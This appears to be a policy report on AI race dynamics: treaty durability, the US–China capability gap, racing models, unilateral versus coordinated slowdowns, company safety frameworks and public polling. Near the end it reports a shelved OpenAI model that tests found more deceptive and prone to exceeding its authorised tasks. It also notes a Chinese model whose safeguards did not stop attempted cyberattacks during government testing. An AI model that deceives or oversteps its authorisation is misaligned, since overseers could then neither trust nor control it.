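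Heinkelmann-Wild examined 115 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew from an international agreement or organisation, or ended its support. His statistical results support the view that institutions last longer when other powerful states remain and are willing to lead, and when the institution has its own staff, rules and authority. Institutions do worse if the problem cannot be solved without the United States. Japan and the EU were able to lead on trade because they had large markets. For AI, European governments could quite easily replace American money for testing, but nobody could replace American control over the leading laboratories. China, the strongest remaining member of a wider agreement, would be an awkward leader for countries that depend on American protection.

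Governments can settle some of this when they write the agreement. The original Pacific trade deal could not take effect without the United States, a problem that the 20 per cent tests in the proposed middle-power agreement avoid. Its drafters should also state what happens if a later exit takes the group below 20 per cent. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. Keeping the agreement in force is of limited use, however, if too few members remain to make its penalties effective.

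Departed members tend to return to agreements, but that is less comforting for AI than for most subjects. The United States announced its first exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017 and rejoined less than four years later, while carbon dioxide accumulated slowly. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs would grow about 600-fold in four years. A new president could rejoin an AI agreement but could not undo the release of a dangerous model in the meantime.

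The most serious difference is that one defector might be enough to cause the harm. Suppose that in the ten-state example no state benefits unless all comply. The dominant state then has 2 if it stays and nothing if it leaves, so it would stay without a penalty. In this sense a shared catastrophe is easier to manage than ordinary pollution. Nordhaus says that a catastrophic threshold might deter a single country from leaving, though not several that changed sides together.

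That result depends on what the dominant state believes. If its leaders consider the danger a hoax, they see a cost of 12 and no benefit, so they will leave. They will also leave if they accept the danger but expect to gain more than 2 by developing the technology alone. The other nine would then each bear a cost of 4.5 for no benefit, and would have no reason to continue. An agreement against superintelligence could therefore be very stable while all the main powers accept its premise, and collapse soon after one of them stops. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal because a nuclear-armed North Korea, though dangerous, does not make other states' restraint pointless.

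Some AI rules, such as those on isolating models during tests, are useful whatever other countries do, so drafters could separate them from a halt to superintelligence. Members would keep the rules on testing, security and incident reports after any exit. They could suspend the limits on training if the United States or China left, as the remaining Trans-Pacific Partnership countries suspended provisions they might want again. Suspension would free the remaining members from limits that no longer protected them, while keeping the text in place in case the absent state returned. But until then, the limits that matter most for loss of control would not bind anyone.

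## Whether rivals follow when one leader slows down

When no agreement limits training, a leading state or company can still choose to slow down. The effect depends first on how far behind its rivals are.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

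That series ends in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. A newer Epoch AI comparison put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, late November 2026). CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

Other analysts think the gap has almost disappeared. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark after a DeepSeek release in September.

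A small percentage gap in scores can represent many months of progress. Near the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on Epoch AI's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145, a difference of less than 6 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, American developers needed more than seven months to make the same gain.

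The gap also depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did so well on general benchmarks that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found it far behind on hacking. The model never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

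All these estimates compare only models that testers can use, and neither country's laboratories release everything they build. Seven months is a reasonable working figure for a slowdown today, with a range of perhaps four to nine.

### How long a seven-month lead lasts

If the leader halves its pace while the follower continues at the leader's old pace, the follower gains half a month's progress on the leader each month, so a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. If the leader stopped completely, the lead would last seven months. A lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the leader's new pace as a fraction of the old one.

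A leader that slows down alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. Suppose it is seven months ahead and the follower keeps its old speed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in seven months. If the leader works at half pace, the follower catches up in 14 months, during which the leader makes seven months' progress. In both cases the frontier ends up seven months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the follower then advances it at the old speed. After that, the leader's slowdown only changes who is in front.

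The delay is shorter when a single company stops. The leading American laboratories are so close together that a year's pause by one of them would delay the frontier by perhaps two or three months. A slowdown by a follower, such as China halving its pace while the United States did not, would not delay the frontier at all.

These calculations assume that the follower would progress just as quickly without the leader, which American officials doubt. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese laboratories deny that their gains came from distillation.

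*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a simple model of such learning, in which the follower's pace is the sum of a part from its own research and a part proportional to its distance behind the leader. The follower learns quickly when it is far behind and less as it catches up, because less remains to copy. The next table applies this rule to a seven-month lead, assuming that the two countries start at the same pace.

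| Follower's initial progress | Lead left after 14 months, if the leader halves its pace | Follower catches up, if the leader halves its pace | Follower catches up, if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from its own research | None | After 14 months | After 7 months |
| A quarter from the leader | 1.5 months | After 19 months | After 8 months |
| Half from the leader | 2.6 months | Never | After 10 months |
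| Four-fifths from the leader | 3.5 months | Never | After 14 months |
| All its own, with chip limits cutting its pace by a quarter | 3.5 months | After 28 months | After 9 months |
| Half from the leader, with chip limits cutting its own research by a quarter | 3.7 months | Never | After 12 months |

A follower that gets half or more of its progress from the leader cannot overtake a leader working at half pace, because its own research is no faster than the leader's. The frontier then moves at half speed for as long as the leader holds back. If the follower produces most of its progress itself, the leader gets little more time than its seven-month lead.

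Nobody has measured how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from learning from the leader. Gan's figure of 81 per cent depends on an assumption about how long catching up would take. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested that a follower about six months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, and Gan calculated what share of the follower's progress would have to come from the leader for that to be true. If catching up really takes eight months, the share is much smaller.

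In Gan's full model, in which AI speeds up research as it improves, halving the rate of learning lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Cutting either by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months. Protecting models from distillation and restricting chips therefore both help a leader that plans to slow down, though each extra month means spending money or straining relations with China, which the model leaves out.

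The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test of both measures. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap could grow to nine months as a result. A leader at half pace would then stay ahead for 18 months instead of 14. It will be hard to tell which measure was responsible, because American models also improved unusually quickly over the same period. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, which the US cannot withhold.

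### What racing models predict

Formal models of races are used to predict how rivals would choose to behave, which calculations about pace take as given. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

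If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster if it wins. With *n* teams, they settle on a safety level of μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower it. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own ability, and in which everyone knows everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

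| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding rivals raises the danger in every row of this example. But it can lower the danger when ability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength, because extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win.

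Knowledge of teams' abilities raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to respond. When all abilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. On this account, a leader that became much more careful than its lead allows would lose to a less careful rival, which is the intuition behind Amodei's wish to protect the American lead while slowing down.

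The model has only one round, and nobody in it can make or check a promise. Later models, in which firms watch each other and react over time, show that knowing a rival has stopped can end a race, although knowing how strong the rival is may encourage one. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster each prefer to stop if, and only if, their rivals stop. When they cannot monitor each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

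Companies can restrain themselves even without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose their speed and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms are more likely to restrain themselves when safety research advances quickly, when the danger is greater and when they care more about the distant future. The last condition is unlikely to hold for a company that expects to run out of money in two years.

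Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint achieves if its rivals do respond. In Gan's scenario, three equally advanced laboratories each spend half their computing power on making models more capable. Gan assumes that at this speed the period in which AI overtakes human experts lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the results describe a scenario rather than forecast the actual risk.

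| Who slows down | Share of computing power the others spend on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory, almost to a stop | 35% | 57% |
| All three, by the same amount | Almost none | 6% |

When one laboratory slows down alone, its two rivals also slow down, but by less, and the laboratory achieves 27 per cent of what a common rule would. For small changes in speed, rivals slow down if the commercial prize for leading is large compared with what they would keep anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. The prize in Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a slight change in its size would determine whether rivals slow down or speed up.

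Laboratories also race harder when they have more competitors. Each would put 11 per cent of its computing power into capabilities if there were two laboratories, 50 per cent if there were three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, if there were four. Racing also weakens the effect of safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House Accord. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent.

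States may differ from companies because they also fear each other's weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, a drawback that the usual case for racing omits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that restraint can benefit the United States directly by giving rivals less reason to start a preventive war. If both are right, some of a rival's effort is a reaction to the leader's and would ease if the leader slowed down, but neither paper shows how much.

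Position in the race also affects the choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to pursue superintelligence. In the model, the front-runner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pressure in an experiment. If this carries over to governments, a slowdown by the leader could make the race safer because the follower would feel less far behind, but it would also bring the follower closer to winning.

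Role-playing exercises include bargaining and mistrust, which equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run states and AI companies. Races destabilised the games, and players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble keeping them intact. The players knew the game was about AI risk and faced no real political or commercial losses, so the sessions are better evidence of how agreements can fail than of how often they would.

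### When one developer refuses

A developer's refusal to slow down matters most when that developer is in the lead. If OpenAI, Anthropic and every Chinese laboratory slowed down while Google continued at the frontier, the frontier would advance at Google's pace. If the developer that refuses is seven months behind, the others can delay the frontier by about seven months before it overtakes them.

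A follower can undo a leader's precautions against misuse without overtaking the leader. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, performed like the best models released four months earlier on a set of narrow hacking tasks. In 2025, models with public weights had been six to ten months behind. An American company that keeps criminals from using its model for hacking may therefore protect the public for only a few months, until someone else publishes a model of similar ability. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

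*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this problem a "unilateralist's curse". When many developers judge the danger for themselves, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Few could afford a frontier model today, but many could afford cheap copies of last year's models.

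Some companies have written the possibility into their own safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the clause reads, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions:

- It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
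- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. The older framework remains in force alongside OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written partly for the EU's AI Act.

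The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition than OpenAI's clause, which requires a particular release by a rival. Google wrote that some safeguards have much less value to society unless all relevant developers apply them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them. It could therefore decline to adopt the protocols simply because others had not.

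Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, but it would then openly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy's central promise, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell short. According to *Time*, the new version commits the company to a delay only if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

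These clauses rest on a sound argument. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a careful company that withholds its own loses customers and prevents little harm. But when several companies reason this way, each cites another's lower standards as a reason to lower its own, while remaining slightly better than the worst. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process in their model, in which teams cut safety a little at a time in response to each other. OpenAI's fourth condition slows this decline but does not stop it, because a company can easily stay more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

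Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, but its refusal did not start a general retreat. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and rejected those on transparency and copyright.

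That is encouraging, but signing added little to what the companies already had to do. The AI Act imposes the same duties on Meta and xAI anyway. The code is one way to show compliance, and a company that stays out has to prove it by other means. xAI's choice suggests that safety rules were not every reluctant company's main objection, and that governments might win more signatures by separating those rules from disputes over copyright. Neither case shows whether rivals would follow a rule that made them release models later than Meta.

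OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that test. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but held it back without waiting for a competitor to do the same. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters. Google went on with its Gemini 4 releases, and OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision served its purpose of keeping a flawed model from the public, but no other developer slowed down and it had little effect on progress at the frontier.

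### Would voters accept it?

A government that slowed its own companies while China continued would need some public support. Most polls cover either safety or competition with China, and only a few measure how people weigh one against the other.

| Poll of Americans | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
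| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the United States might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate regulation with other countries, or act independently | 51% coordinate, 49% independently |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is that the United States leads in AI | 43% extremely or very important |

The first result, from Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), looks like overwhelming support for restraint. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question did not mention that caution could put the United States at a disadvantage. Change Research named the disadvantage in its survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority supported stricter rules, without giving its size, and that more Republicans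 favoured regulation than opposed it. An earlier survey by the same company found that most voters also wanted to slow China's AI development, so they would prefer not to have to choose between safety and keeping up with China.

Mentioning China does shift opinion. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, the share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent after respondents considered Chinese leadership in AI, but half still preferred limits. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that also found support for limits, but a coalition of artists and other creative workers, who have their own reasons to want limits, paid for it.

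Fox News found a partisan split on cooperation, with six in ten Democrats wanting to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans preferring to act independently. This makes a treaty harder but leaves room for national rules. Pew Research Center (2026) found that fewer than half of Americans consider leadership in AI very important, which weakens the claim that no president could risk giving up part of the lead.

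None of these questions covers whether people would support a pause if China refused one. Stricter rules might mean reporting duties or age limits for chatbots, which would require voters to give up much less than a halt to training would. Respondents also answered before any such policy had caused them to lose a job or a product.

### Unilateral and coordinated restraint compared

| Who slows down | Time gained at the frontier | Risk covered | Ease of reversal |
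|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Up to its lead over the next company, usually a few months at most | Its own models, plus a small effect on rivals | Very easy: the company can change its mind |
| All American companies, under federal law | About seven months, or more if China learns heavily from them or lacks chips | Most frontier development, but not Chinese models | Harder: Congress must change the law, unless it lets officials grant waivers |
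| The United States and China, under a verified agreement | As long as both comply | Nearly all frontier development, while other countries remain behind | Legally slow, with four to 12 months' notice in existing proposals, but quick for a state that cheats |

In Gan's model of two countries, a short pause by the leader alone can reduce risk almost as much as a joint pause. If an American-style leader pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if both countries pause. A longer pause requires an agreement, because a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after a year. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 per cent.

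These figures differ greatly from those for the three laboratories because the leading country starts ahead and can finish first. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI to block a dangerous project elsewhere. If the other country's project continues instead, the chance of catastrophe after the same 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent. The case for relying on a leader's restraint therefore depends heavily on what the leader could do to others once it had won, which revives the fear of domination that makes rivals race.

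A joint pause also becomes harder to sustain over time, because computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause in Gan's model, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither side's AI had improved. Each government then has to monitor the other more closely to detect secret work in time, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to it.

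In Gan's example, the pause could last about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the governments would never begin. Committing both countries to the same verified safety research extends the pause to about 25 months, because cooperation becomes safer and cheating less tempting. The example leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which would make both governments less willing to pay for monitoring.

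All these periods are shorter when the rival is better equipped. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of a pause. Two such countries could not begin an agreement at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost.
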